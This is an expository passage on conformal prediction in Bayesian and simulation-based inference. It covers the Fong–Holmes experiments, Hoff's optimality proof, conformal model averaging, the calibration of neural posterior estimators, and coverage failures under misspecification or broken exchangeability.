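Reweighting works badly when a few samples carry nearly all the weight. This is usually measured by the effective sample size, 1/(w₁² + … + w_T²), which equals T when the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single sample dominates. It falls as the candidate moves away from what the model predicts. On the diabetes data it fell faster under a prior that made the predictions too narrow, so the approximation is weakest where the conformal correction is most needed. Fong and Holmes still judged it large enough there at 80% coverage. They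 warn that the method may fail if the new case has very high leverage, meaning that it alone can shift the posterior substantially. The first sample taken during a flood might have that much leverage in a model with a separate flood effect. Models with very many parameters are also difficult. The guarantee is exact only if the sampling error is negligible.

A leave-one-out version scores each case with a posterior fitted to the other n cases. Deliu and Liseo (2025) derive its weights in the same way in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*. Each weight is proportional to f(y | x, θ_t) / f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ_t), because the posterior must include the candidate and exclude the case being scored. A sample that gives yᵢ a tiny density therefore gets a huge weight, whereas add-one-in weights involve no such division. Leave-one-out also needs a separate set of weights for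 every case, but it is still the better choice where the add-one-in score is undefined, as in a noiseless Gaussian process, which passes exactly through every point it is fitted to.

Some models require no sampling. When the data are normal and the prior is conjugate, the two versions rank the cases identically, and a formula gives the end points of the interval. Deliu and Liseo show that the two rankings can differ for binomial counts, and for those they give a formula based on a simpler score, the distance from the posterior predictive mean.

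They also recommend split conformal prediction with a Bayesian model, because it needs no weights. Fong and Holmes, by contrast, say that add-one-in is much faster than splitting. They are considering an analyst who has already run MCMC on all the data and would have to rerun it on a subset in order to split. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) combines the two methods by using add-one-in weights to score separate calibration cases from one set of posterior samples. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes add-one-in as the method analysts normally use to avoid repeated refitting.

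### Experiments at 80% coverage

Fong and Holmes compared conformal Bayes with ordinary Bayesian prediction sets on several small data sets. They randomly split each data set 50 times into 70% for fitting and 30% for testing, with a target coverage of 80%. In the table, size is the average interval length in standard deviations of the outcome or, for the two medical classification tasks, the average number of labels per prediction set.

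| Data and prior | Bayes coverage | Bayes size | Conformal Bayes coverage | Conformal Bayes size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, reasonable prior | 0.806 | 1.84 | 0.808 | 1.87 |
| Diabetes, prior forces the noise to be small | 0.563 | 1.14 | 0.809 | 1.87 |
| Diabetes, prior forces the coefficients towards zero | 0.779 | 2.56 | 0.809 | 2.60 |
| Boston house prices | 0.860 | 1.35 | 0.800 | 1.12 |
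| Breast cancer | 0.990 | 1.06 | 0.812 | 0.81 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.955 | 1.31 | 0.815 | 0.93 |

The diabetes dataset contains disease progression and ten other measurements for 442 patients. With a reasonable prior, the Bayesian intervals were well calibrated, and the conformal Bayes intervals were about 2% wider. With a prior concentrated on very low noise, Bayesian coverage fell to 0.563, while conformal Bayes kept coverage at 0.809 by widening the intervals from 1.14 to 1.87.

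The conformal intervals were no wider under this bad prior than under the good one. This is probably because the prior mostly changed the scale of the predictive density rather than the ranking of the cases, and conformal prediction uses only the ranking. The prior that pushed the coefficients towards zero discarded most of the information in the ten measurements, and no choice of cut-off can restore it. Coverage was again 0.809, but the intervals were 40% wider than under a reasonable prior.

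Conformal Bayes intervals were also no narrower than those from full conformal prediction with an ordinary lasso, which uses no prior and gave a width of 1.86. The split version gave 1.95. Fong and Holmes call the comparison somewhat misleading because the lasso benefited from a penalty they had tuned once and then held fixed. Retuning it for every candidate would have taken 17 minutes instead of 12 seconds. Conformal Bayes took 0.7 seconds after the MCMC run.

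Bayesian intervals can also be too wide. When errors have heavy tails, as in the Boston data, a Gaussian model with the right variance tends to give 80% intervals that cover too much (84% if the errors follow a Laplace distribution). Conformal Bayes cut the average interval length on the Boston data by 17%.

The breast cancer result is harder to call an improvement. The task is to classify 569 tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements of cell nuclei. The Bayesian set is the smallest one that holds at least 80% of the predictive probability. It must contain at least one label, and the model is so accurate that one label is nearly always right, so its coverage of 0.990 mostly reflects an easy problem, not bad probabilities. Conformal Bayes can get down to 80% only by returning empty sets, which it did in 18.6% of cases. Its other sets each contained a single label, which was wrong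 0.2% of the time. On the Parkinson's data, which come from 195 voice recordings, 7% of the conformal sets were empty and 12.4% of the single labels were wrong, compared with 6.4% for Bayes. The Bayesian model returned both labels in 31% of cases.

An empty prediction set is certain to be wrong, and the user knows it. Following Melluish and colleagues, Fong and Holmes interpret an empty set as an inability to make any prediction at the requested confidence level, and suggest that reporting the model's probability may be more informative. A simpler remedy for tumours would be to request 99% coverage.

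Their last experiment used five simulated groups of ten cases. The Bayesian model gave each group its own regression line but assumed the same noise in every group, which was false in one scenario. Conformal Bayes fitted the same model to all the data but ranked each case only against its own group, which guarantees coverage within each group if the cases there are exchangeable.

| Group | True noise (standard deviation) | Bayes coverage | Bayes length | Conformal Bayes coverage | Conformal Bayes length |
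|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 0.826 | 3.65 | 0.786 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.522 | 3.61 | 0.812 | 7.27 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.974 | 3.59 | 0.824 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 1.000 | 3.57 | 0.836 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.826 | 3.61 | 0.796 | 3.47 |
| All | | 0.830 | 3.61 | 0.811 | 3.65 |

The Bayesian intervals had acceptable overall coverage (0.830), but coverage in individual groups ranged from 0.522 to 1.000. The conformal Bayes intervals had almost the same average length but were wider for noisier groups. In the scenario where the shared-noise assumption was true, both methods had the right coverage, but the conformal intervals were 13% longer because each group had only ten cases to set its cut-off.

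Deliu and Liseo found a similar pattern with simulated binomial counts and a 90% target. Under a neutral prior, the ordinary Bayesian intervals already had good coverage, and conformal prediction offered no clear benefit. Under strong priors that conflicted with the data, Bayesian coverage fell below the target, while the conformal intervals stayed above it and grew wider.

### Hoff's optimality result

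Any symmetric score would have kept the coverage in these experiments, so they don't explain why anyone should choose a predictive density over another score. Hoff (2021), in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control*, proved that scoring by posterior predictive density gives the smallest expected set size, averaged over the prior, among all procedures with the same coverage. The result is for independent draws from an unknown distribution, with no inputs and a prior over that distribution.

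The core of the argument is short. Put the n known values and the new one into a bag and forget their order. Each value is then equally likely to be the new one, whatever the true distribution. Hoff shows that a procedure with exactly 80% coverage for every distribution must accept 80% of the values in practically every bag, so the only freedom left is which ones. Accepting the value yᵢ enlarges the set that the analyst reports when the other n values are the known data. The cost in expected size is therefore proportional to p(others), the density that the prior gives to those data. The cheapest choice is to accept the values for which p(others) is smallest. But

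p(whole bag) = p(others) × p(yᵢ | others),

and the left side is the same for every value in the bag. So the cheapest values to accept are those with the highest p(yᵢ | others), which is the posterior predictive density.

Coverage does not require a flexible prior. Hoff notes that even a prior concentrated entirely on normal distributions gives exact coverage for any continuous distribution. The prediction sets should be small if the true distribution is normal and may be large if it is far from normal. In a related calculation for normal data in two dimensions, the optimal 90% region had close to half the area of the standard one when the data agreed with the prior, and a larger area when they disagreed.

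Later papers sometimes cite the theorem for more than it proves. The optimal score leaves out the case being scored, while Fong and Holmes's score includes it. The theorem about conformal prediction also covers only outcomes without inputs. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) cites it for the score that includes the case, in a regression with inputs. Including the case doesn't matter for normal data, because both scores give the same ranking, but Deliu and Liseo's binomial example shows that the rankings can differ.

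Still, the result supports Stanton and colleagues' aim that wrong assumptions should widen the prediction sets rather than reduce coverage. In their own application, they use a Bayesian model to choose which experiment to run next, for instance in a search for new drugs, so past results influence which case comes next. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to data collected this way, though the coverage of their chosen experiments often improved in practice.

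### Averaging over several models

An analyst may have several candidate models and no good reason to pick one. Bayesian model averaging gives each model a posterior probability, based on how well it predicted the data, and mixes their predictions with those weights. Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong (2025), in *CBMA*, use the mixture as a conformal score:

p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D⁺) = Σₖ P(Mₖ | D⁺) × pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ, D⁺),

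where Mₖ is the k-th model and pₖ is its posterior predictive density.

Weights computed from the known cases alone would break the symmetry, so here they also depend on the candidate. Each model's weight is its probability given the known data, multiplied by the density it gives the candidate and rescaled so that the weights sum to one. This applies the add-one-in idea to whole models. Bhagwat and colleagues prove that the resulting score is the posterior predictive density of one larger Bayesian model in which the identity of the correct model is unknown, so it is symmetric for the same reason as before. They also show that if the true model is on the list, then with enough data the prediction sets become as small on average as those from the true model alone.

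Their experiments again aimed for 80% coverage. In the first, the true curve was quadratic, and two of the three candidate models each lacked a term. With 100 simulated cases, the average interval length was 0.535 for the averaged score, 0.534 for the true model, and 0.547 and 0.577 for the two wrong ones. The standard errors were about 0.008, so only the worst model's intervals were clearly longer.

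In the second experiment, none of the 11 candidate models was true. In one setting, the conformal intervals had length 3.99 with the simplest model, between 2.70 and 2.92 with the other ten, and 2.68 with model averaging, with standard errors of about 0.09. Ordinary Bayesian model averaging, with no conformal step, gave longer intervals, at 3.16, and had 83% coverage. On samples of California house prices, Bhagwat and colleagues compared their method with a majority vote, which keeps the values that most of the separate conformal sets contain. The majority-vote intervals were 8% longer than theirs with 50 cases and 15% longer with 150.

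Model averaging protects against a bad choice of model, but its gain over a reasonable choice is too small to distinguish from noise in these tests. With a lot of data, the weights usually settle on a single model, even if all the models are wrong, and the benefit of averaging fades.

The model probabilities P(Mₖ | D) are the same kind of quantity as the theory weights in the Scientist AI proposal. Coverage does not check them, because the guarantee would also hold for a symmetric rule that gave most of the weight to the worst model. Bad weights would show up, if at all, as larger prediction sets.

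### What the 80% refers to

An 80% credible interval has an 80% probability of containing the answer, given the observed data and a correct model, whereas the 80% of a conformal set is an average over data sets. A Bayesian can object, much as Snell and Griffiths do, that most of those data sets were never observed. Fong and Holmes's appendix gives an extreme example from a study of household radon levels, in which one Minnesota county had a single measurement. For a first-floor reading in that county, conformal Bayes returned an empty set at a 50% target and the whole number line at any higher target. Nobody who sees an empty set can believe it has a 50% chance of containing the answer. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns how often such sets contain the answer over many repetitions.

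A Bayesian can accept the guarantee before the data arrive, because the proof works for any exchangeable distribution, including one that expresses somebody's beliefs. Anyone who regards the cases as exchangeable should therefore expect the set to contain the true outcome at least 80% of the time. The dispute is over whether that number still applies once the data are known, and in general it doesn't. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about reading conformal sets as coming from a single probability distribution over the next outcome. That reading requires an extra assumption, which analysts can make in more than one way. Treating the resulting distribution as a state of belief and updating it case by case also runs into known problems of coherence, the requirement that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another.

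A Bayesian's stated 80% probability is only as good as the model behind it. Fraser, whom Wasserman quotes with approval, regarded it as misrepresentation to call a figure a probability when it doesn't match the long-run frequency. Wasserman adds that a standard Bayesian method for estimating an entire distribution curve, based on the Dirichlet process prior, can produce 95% bands with zero coverage for some true curves. *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2011), a response to Fraser's paper, answers that frequentist criteria don't bind Bayesian inference, and that it is debatable whether the mismatch should worry anyone. The mismatch matters more when other people have to rely on the number. Deliu and Liseo give the example of clinical trials, where US regulators require explicit control of error rates even for Bayesian designs.

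Fong and Holmes find the Bayesian argument more persuasive when an expert has chosen the prior carefully, because it concerns the actual data. They prefer conformal intervals when the model is in doubt, and note that frequentist claims can at least be refuted. For example, the river authority could count how often its sets contain the laboratory result. They recommend reporting both intervals and treating a large difference between them as an informal sign that the model is wrong.

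That check would have detected the problem with the prior on the noise in the diabetes data, where the two lengths were 1.14 and 1.87. It would have missed the one with the prior on the coefficients, where the lengths were 2.56 and 2.60 even though both intervals were about 40% wider than they needed to be.

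## Credible sets from neural posterior and likelihood estimators

In many sciences the unknown is a parameter of a simulator, such as the infection rate in an epidemic model or the masses of two colliding black holes, rather than the next observation. Conformal calibration carries over almost unchanged, and one of its main difficulties, getting calibration cases with known answers, goes away. Whoever runs the simulator chooses the parameter, so they can generate as many such cases as computing time allows. However, the coverage holds for simulated data, which may differ from real data.

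### Learning a posterior from simulations

A simulator takes a parameter θ and generates data x through a series of chance events. It is easy to run, but its likelihood p(x | θ) is usually impossible to calculate, because that would mean summing the probabilities of every sequence of chance events that could have led to x. In simulation-based inference, the analyst instead draws many values of θ from the prior, runs the simulator on each, and trains a network on the resulting pairs.

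Neural posterior estimation trains a network to output a density over θ for any x. Training maximises the average log density that the network assigns to the θ that generated each simulated x, and the exact posterior would achieve the highest average. Neural likelihood estimation instead trains a model of the likelihood. The analyst multiplies this likelihood by the prior and draws posterior samples with MCMC, which must be rerun for each new observation.

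Neural ratio estimation turns the problem into classification. Half of the training pairs stay as simulated, and in the other half the values of θ are shuffled, so that they no longer match the data. The best possible classifier gives a pair the probability

d = p(θ, x) / [p(θ, x) + p(θ) p(x)]

of being a matched one. Rearranging gives d/(1 − d) = p(x | θ)/p(x), and multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the posterior.

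All of these networks can be overconfident, meaning that their credible regions contain the true θ less often than stated. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested them on seven problems, ranging from a toy model to gravitational waves, along with older methods that keep the parameters whose simulated data resemble the real data. They simulated fresh pairs and counted how often the true θ lay inside the estimator's highest posterior density region, the smallest region that holds a stated share of the estimated probability. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but even large numbers of simulations (up to 131,072) did not reliably fix it. Averaging five separately trained networks raised the coverage, though not always by enough.

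Hermans and colleagues consider overconfidence the more harmful error, because a region that is too small rules out values that may be right and can send research in the wrong direction, while one that is too large fails to exclude some wrong values. They also point out that an estimator can have perfect coverage at every level without learning anything, by ignoring the data and always returning the prior.

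Several groups have tried to build calibration into training. Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, compute, for each simulated pair, the smallest credible level whose region contains the true θ. For a calibrated network these levels are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the training penalises departures from uniformity. The penalty can't replace the usual training objective, because a network that always returned the prior would also minimise it. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, describes another penalty, called balancing, and the use of Bayesian neural networks when simulations are scarce. Balanced networks were often calibrated or underconfident. Unlike conformal calibration, these methods improve the posterior itself, but they offer no finite-sample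 guarantee.

### Calibrating on simulated cases

The conformal version takes a trained estimator p̂(θ | x) and leaves it as it is:

1. Draw a value of θ from the prior and run the simulator on it to get x. Repeat until there are B pairs, none of them from the training data.
2. Give each pair the nonconformity score −p̂(θ | x), using the θ that actually produced the data.
3. Compute the threshold from these scores and apply it to the real observation, as in split conformal prediction.

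If someone draws a new θ from the same prior and runs the same simulator, the region contains that θ with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is an average over the prior, the simulator's randomness and the calibration set.

The method needs an estimator that works for any x, because it has to score thousands of different simulated data sets with one fixed function. Some estimators instead concentrate their simulations on parameters that suit a single observation, which makes even their coverage hard to check. To measure it, Hermans and colleagues had to repeat the whole procedure for 300 observations, which took about 2,800 days of processor time per method, compared with 200 for the general-purpose networks.

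*Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2023) applies the procedure to variational inference, which looks for the member of a convenient family of distributions closest to the posterior. Its method, CANVI, calibrates several candidate networks, keeps the one with the smallest average region, and recalibrates it on new simulations. The second calibration is necessary because the choice of network depended on the first calibration set. The extra cases require only more simulator runs.

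In one of their tests, they trained the same kind of network with three objectives to estimate two parameters of a time series whose volatility changes over time. ELBO and IWBO tend to produce distributions that concentrate on one peak, while FAVI, which is also the objective of neural posterior estimation, rewards covering all the plausible values.

| Training objective | Coverage of 90% regions before calibration | Coverage after calibration | Average size of calibrated 95% regions |
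|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 2% | 90% | 1.32 |
| IWBO | 33% | 90% | 1.42 |
| FAVI | 88% | 90% | 0.75 |

Calibration corrected the coverage of a network whose regions had missed the true value 98% of the time, but the regions were still almost twice as large as those of the best network. The difference in size was far greater in a problem with 11 parameters describing a galaxy's light, where the ELBO network's 90% regions had 58% coverage. Calibration raised this to 90%, but for 95% coverage the density cut-off fell to zero within machine precision, so the region was unbounded.

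### Coverage given the data and coverage given the parameter

Suppose the river authority has a simulator of nitrate leaking from farmland. The parameter θ is the leak rate, in units that make its prior Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to θ and outputs the reading x. The exact posterior is Gaussian with mean x/2 and standard deviation 0.71. The table compares three intervals for θ. A reading of 2.83 and a leak rate of 2 are each two standard deviations above their averages.

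| Interval | Average coverage | Coverage given x = 2.83 | Coverage given θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 ± 1.163 (the exact posterior) | 90% | 90% | 63% |
| x ± 1.645 (ignores the prior) | 90% | 63% | 90% |
| 0 ± 1.645 (ignores the data) | 90% | 63% | 0% |

Conformal calibration could produce any of these intervals, depending on whether the score measures the distance of θ from x/2, from x or from 0. Its guarantee applies only to the first column of percentages.

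A Bayesian wants coverage given the data, and the exact posterior provides it for every x. It doesn't provide 90% coverage for every θ. On a river that leaks at rate 2, its 90% interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. This shortfall matters if the authority uses the simulator mainly on heavily farmed rivers, where high leak rates are common. The simulator would be right and the posterior exact, but the prior would not describe those rivers.

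If a set covers every fixed θ at the stated rate, its coverage does not depend on the prior. Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, describe the usual way to build such a set. For each candidate θ, the analyst simulates data sets under that θ and computes a test statistic for each, such as one based on the likelihood. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose statistic is at least as large as that of the real data, and the confidence set keeps every θ with a p-value of at least α. This resembles a conformal p-value, except that the comparison data are all simulated at the candidate θ instead of at values drawn from the prior. Simulating many data sets for every possible θ would take too long, so analysts simulate one for each of many values and fit a smooth curve through the results. This makes the coverage approximate, with an error that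 shrinks as the number of simulations grows.

### CP4SBI: local cut-offs

Patel and colleagues apply one density cut-off to all observations, but posteriors of different widths need different cut-offs. So even if the network recovers the exact posterior, their regions are not generally the correct credible region for each x, contrary to their claim. Suppose half of the authority's readings come in calm weather, when the posterior has a standard deviation of 1, and half during floods, when it has a standard deviation of 3. With exact posteriors and a 90% target, a single density cut-off gives 96% coverage in calm weather and 84% in floods.

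*CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos et al., 2025) makes the cut-off depend on x. No method can guarantee exact coverage for every x without further assumptions, so the paper offers two approximations, one based on a regression tree and one on transformed scores.

The tree variant, LoCart, fits a regression tree that predicts the nonconformity score from x. The tree divides the possible values of x into regions with similar scores, and each region gets its own conformal threshold from the calibration cases in it. If the tree was fit on data separate from the calibration set, the cases within a region are exchangeable, and coverage is at least 1 − α in each region as well as overall.

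The other variant, CDF, keeps the calibration set whole and changes the score. For each pair, it draws 1,000 samples from the estimated posterior at x and computes the share whose score is no higher than θ's. This share is the level of the smallest of the network's credible regions that contains θ, the same quantity that Falkiewicz and colleagues use in training. The conformal threshold is therefore a credible level. If it is 0.97, for example, the analyst reports the network's 97% regions to get 90% coverage. Hermans and colleagues had already suggested choosing the level this way, but without the correction for a finite calibration set.

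The flood example shows when each variant helps. The second pair of columns is for a network whose distribution is too narrow in floods, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of the true 3.

| 90% target, many calibration cases | Exact network: calm | Exact network: flood | Overconfident in floods: calm | Overconfident in floods: flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own credible region | 90% | 90% | 90% | 59% |
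| One density cut-off | 96% | 84% | 99% | 81% |
| Transformed scores | 90% | 90% | 99% | 81% |
| Tree that separates floods from calm weather | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Transformed scores remove differences in width that the network estimates correctly. They also correct a network that is equally overconfident everywhere, because one higher credible level is then right for every x. They can't correct errors that differ between kinds of data, since all observations share a threshold. A tree that sets a separate threshold for each group of observations can correct these errors if it finds the right split and has enough cases on each side.

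In the theorems of *CP4SBI*, the transformed scores reach the right coverage for each x only in the limit where the estimated posterior becomes exact and the calibration set and number of posterior samples grow without bound. At a fixed credible level, the gap between actual and stated coverage is at most √(δ/2), where δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true posteriors at x. For the network that reports half the true standard deviation, δ is 0.32 and the bound is 40 percentage points. The actual gap at the 90% level is 31 points, so the bound is moderately loose. The tree variant doesn't need an accurate posterior, but its limit result requires regions that keep getting smaller while each still contains enough calibration cases.

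Transformed scores have a further advantage for likelihood models. The product of the prior and an estimated likelihood differs from the posterior by the factor 1/p(x), which varies with the observation x. The product is still a valid score, but a single cut-off would be strict for some observations and lenient for others. The transformed score compares θ only with other parameter values at the same x, so the unknown factor cancels. However, computing it requires posterior samples for every calibration case, which for a likelihood model means thousands of MCMC runs.

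With 1,000 samples, the transformed score also has a limited range. If a network is so overconfident that, in more than 10% of calibration cases, every sample fits better than the true θ, the threshold for 90% coverage is 1 and the region includes every parameter.

### The ten benchmarks

Cabezas and colleagues tested both variants on ten standard problems for which samples from the true posterior are available. They used 10,000 simulations per problem, 80% for training the posterior network and 20% for calibration, and aimed for 90% coverage. To measure coverage given the data, they took an observation, drew 1,000 parameters from its true posterior and counted how many fell inside the region. They mainly report the average distance of this coverage from 90%, over several observations and 50 repetitions.

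On 8 of the 10 problems, both variants were significantly better than the network's own credible regions, the single conformal cut-off and a method that recalibrates posterior samples. A notable exception was the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, where the single cut-off did best. Average coverage stayed close to 90% for all the conformal methods but not for the network's own regions or the recalibration method. With a diffusion model in place of the usual network, the tree variant was among the best on 7 of the 10 problems. Diffusion models produce posterior samples without a density, so the score came from smoothing the samples.

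The tree variant needs many calibration cases. With 2,000 simulations in total, only 400 were left for calibration, and the tree did about as well as the single cut-off. Transformed scores, which don't divide up the calibration set, did well on 9 of 10 problems. With 20,000 simulations, each variant did well on 7 problems and the single cut-off on 5.

These regions are not very local. Cabezas and colleagues required at least 300 calibration cases in each region of the tree at the 10,000 budget, so 2,000 cases allow at most six regions. Six thresholds can only separate broad kinds of data, and the data in one benchmark have 100 dimensions. Smaller regions would have noisier thresholds. Coverage within a region has a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 300 cases and about 3.3 points with 75, the minimum they used for the smallest budget, according to the Beta distribution for calibration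 sets.

The proof for the tree variant also requires one part of the calibration set to build the tree and another to set the thresholds. In their experiments, Cabezas and colleagues use all the cases for both, which leaves more cases in each region, and they report little effect on average coverage. The local guarantee no longer applies, though. The algorithm chooses splits that separate high scores from low ones, and some of the differences it finds are due to chance. A region whose scores are low partly by chance gets a threshold that is too low for new cases. The minimum region size limits this effect, and the measured coverage suggests that it was small here. The transformed scores avoid the problem because they involve no fitting on the calibration cases.

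For most of the ten problems, true posterior samples exist for only ten observations, so the main figure gives limited evidence on coverage given the data, however many times the training was repeated. Cabezas and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on a model of electrical activity in a column of the brain's cortex, where nobody knows the true posterior. For all three pairs of parameters, the network's own regions were small and those from the single cut-off were large. The tree variant gave a different size for each pair, as a method that adapts would, but without the true posterior nobody can tell whether the sizes were right.

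Cabezas, Rodrigues and Izbicki (2026) estimate how much a threshold could have differed with another calibration set in *A Three-Way Testing Framework for Quantifying Epistemic Calibration Uncertainty in SBI*. They put a confidence interval around the threshold by picking a lower and a higher score from the same sorted list. In a region with 300 cases and a 90% target, a 95% interval runs roughly from the 260th score to the 280th. Parameters that score below the interval count as inside the credible region, those above it as outside, and those in between as undetermined. The chance of wrongly placing a given parameter inside is then at most 2.5%, and so is the chance of wrongly placing it outside, provided that the scores in the tree's region are distributed as they are at the actual observation. In their tests, the undetermined band shrank as the calibration set grew from 1,000 to 4,000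 simulations. With 8,000 simulations, it was still wide for one pair of parameters in the brain model, so an analyst can see where more simulations would be useful.

### Conformal summaries of a given posterior

Conformal methods can also describe a posterior the analyst already has, without any claim about the truth. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (Bariletto, Ho and Rinaldo, 2025) deals with parameters that have no natural order, such as a division of hospital patients into groups. MCMC can draw thousands of such divisions from the posterior, but there is no obvious way to turn them into an interval.

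Their method needs only a measure of distance between two parameter values. It splits the posterior draws into two sets. Each draw in the calibration set gets a score for how close it lies to the draws in the other set, on average, with nearby draws counting most:

s(θ) = (1/S) [exp(−γ D(θ, θ₁)) + … + exp(−γ D(θ, θ_S))],

where D is the distance, θ₁ to θ_S are the draws in the other set, and γ controls how fast the influence of a draw fades with distance. A high score here means a typical value, so the credible region keeps the parameters whose scores are not among the lowest 10% or so of the calibration scores.

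The exchangeable cases are the posterior draws, so the region contains the next draw from the posterior with probability at least 90%. Equivalently, it holds at least 90% of the posterior's probability on average. Bariletto and colleagues state that "coverage" in their paper means posterior probability content. Their bound implies that, with 1,000 independent calibration draws and no ties among the scores, the region holds between about 85.5% and 94.5% of the posterior for 95% of calibration sets. The Beta distribution gives a tighter range, about two points either side of 90%. MCMC draws are not independent, so Bariletto and colleagues recommend keeping only widely spaced ones.

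Their example shows how a posterior can differ from the truth. They simulated 100 points from three clusters and fitted a model that had to infer the grouping. The posterior gave substantial probability to two, three and four clusters, and the most typical grouping merged two of the true clusters. The method had described the posterior correctly, and its regions would contain their stated share of the posterior even if the model were badly wrong. Their p-values also describe only the posterior. An analyst can use one to check whether "all patients belong to a single group" is typical of the posterior, but a low p-value is not independent evidence against the hypothesis.

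### When the real data do not come from the simulator

Hermans and colleagues assumed a correct simulator, and Patel and colleagues left incorrect ones to future work. In the nitrate example, suppose the real sensor reads 2 units too high and the simulator omits this error. The exact posterior interval, x/2 ± 1.163, then has 59% coverage on real readings even if the prior is right. Running 10,000 more calibration simulations wouldn't change the coverage, because the cut-off is already correct for the simulated sensor.

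Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, measured the effect on real images. The task was to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from a picture, for which almost no labelled photographs from orbit exist. Dolgov trained networks on 28,000 computer-generated images and calibrated their error regions to 90% coverage on 1,000 others. The networks were ordinary regression models, not posterior estimators, but the calibration procedure was of the same kind. Coverage held on further generated images, but on photographs of a real mock-up it was 21–38% in diffuse light and 9–15% under a lamp that imitates the sun.

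The generated images had the right geometry but used a simple formula for reflected light, which misses the glare and hard shadows on metal and foil. For the networks that did best on generated images, the average rotation error rose from about 0.3 radians on those images to about 1.5 under the lamp, and a region sized for the smaller errors misses most of the larger ones. Adjusting the networks' internal normalisation to the real images raised coverage under the lamp only to 11–20%. The output gave no sign of the failure because the regions' thresholds were set in simulation.

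Confidence sets for every fixed θ have the same weakness. Tomaselli and colleagues explain that these sets come from testing whether each θ is the true one, and if the simulator is wrong, no θ is. They instead target the projection parameter, the θ whose simulated data lie closest to the real distribution under a chosen distance. Their confidence sets for it use many independent real observations and remain valid when the simulator is wrong. They also offer a test of whether the simulator fits the real data at all.

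But the projection parameter may not be the quantity the scientist wanted. In the nitrate example, a simulator with θ set 2 units too high would reproduce the faulty sensor's readings perfectly. The projection parameter is then the true leak rate plus 2, and a test of fit on readings from that one river would not detect the error. To discover it, the authority would need some rivers where it had measured the leak by other means.

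## What the exchangeability assumption requires and what happens when it fails

A simulator that omits a sensor fault produces calibration cases that differ from real ones. Real calibration cases can also differ from the new case, because the world has changed or the analyst has reused data. The standard guarantee no longer applies in either situation, but analysts can often limit the loss of coverage and sometimes undo it.

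### The prediction set as a permutation test

Statisticians, including Wasserman, usually describe a conformal set as the result of testing, for each candidate, whether the new answer equals it. In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and Aaditya Ramdas instead test the hypothesis that all n+1 cases, including the new one with the candidate filled in, are exchangeable. The prediction set contains the candidates for which a permutation test does not reject this hypothesis.

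The nine nitrate samples and the candidate value of 7 milligrams per litre make ten cases, which have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. The test statistic is the score of whichever case comes last. Each case comes last in a tenth of the orders, so the test gives the same p-value as the split conformal calculation, 0.2.

The test applies to the ten cases together, so it cannot distinguish a wrong candidate from a change in the river. If the river has changed since calibration, the test may reject the true answer much more than 20% of the time, and the output looks the same as if only wrong answers had been rejected.

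The data must be exchangeable, but the model does not have to treat the cases alike. A permutation test is valid for any statistic if the analyst recomputes it for every order of the data. The symmetric fit in full conformal prediction saves computation because all the orders share one fitted model. A model that gave more weight to recent samples could need millions of fits for each candidate.

### Five ways to break exchangeability

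The data may drift over time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, predicted how much electricity two Australian states would transfer between them, using prices and demand recorded over two and a half years in the late 1990s. Full conformal prediction with a 90% target had average coverage of 85.2%. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, coverage was 89.9%. Most of the shortfall came in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier.

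Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) applied split conformal prediction with a 90% target to 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise from sections of aircraft wing. Coverage was 90.2% on ordinary test cases, but fell to 82.2% when they chose test cases to favor certain inputs, such as low frequencies.

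The relation between the inputs and the answer may also change. In a simulation by Barber and colleagues, the inputs kept the same distribution throughout, but the answer, apart from noise, was 2x₁ + x₂ for the first 500 cases, −2x₂ − x₃ for the next 1,000, and 2x₃ + x₄ for the last 500. Coverage dropped steeply after each change and averaged 83.5%.

Calibration cases may leak into training. Suppose a network trained on 200 of the 1,000 calibration cases and memorised their answers, so that these cases have the lowest scores. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 901st smallest score, which is only the 701st smallest of the other 800. Coverage on fresh cases is therefore 701/801, or 87.5%. If half of the calibration cases had leaked, it would be 80%. The shortfall is easy to miss with a public benchmark. An analyst who calibrates on a random half of the benchmark and tests on the other half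 will measure 90%, because the network has memorised about the same share of both halves, but coverage on new questions will be lower.

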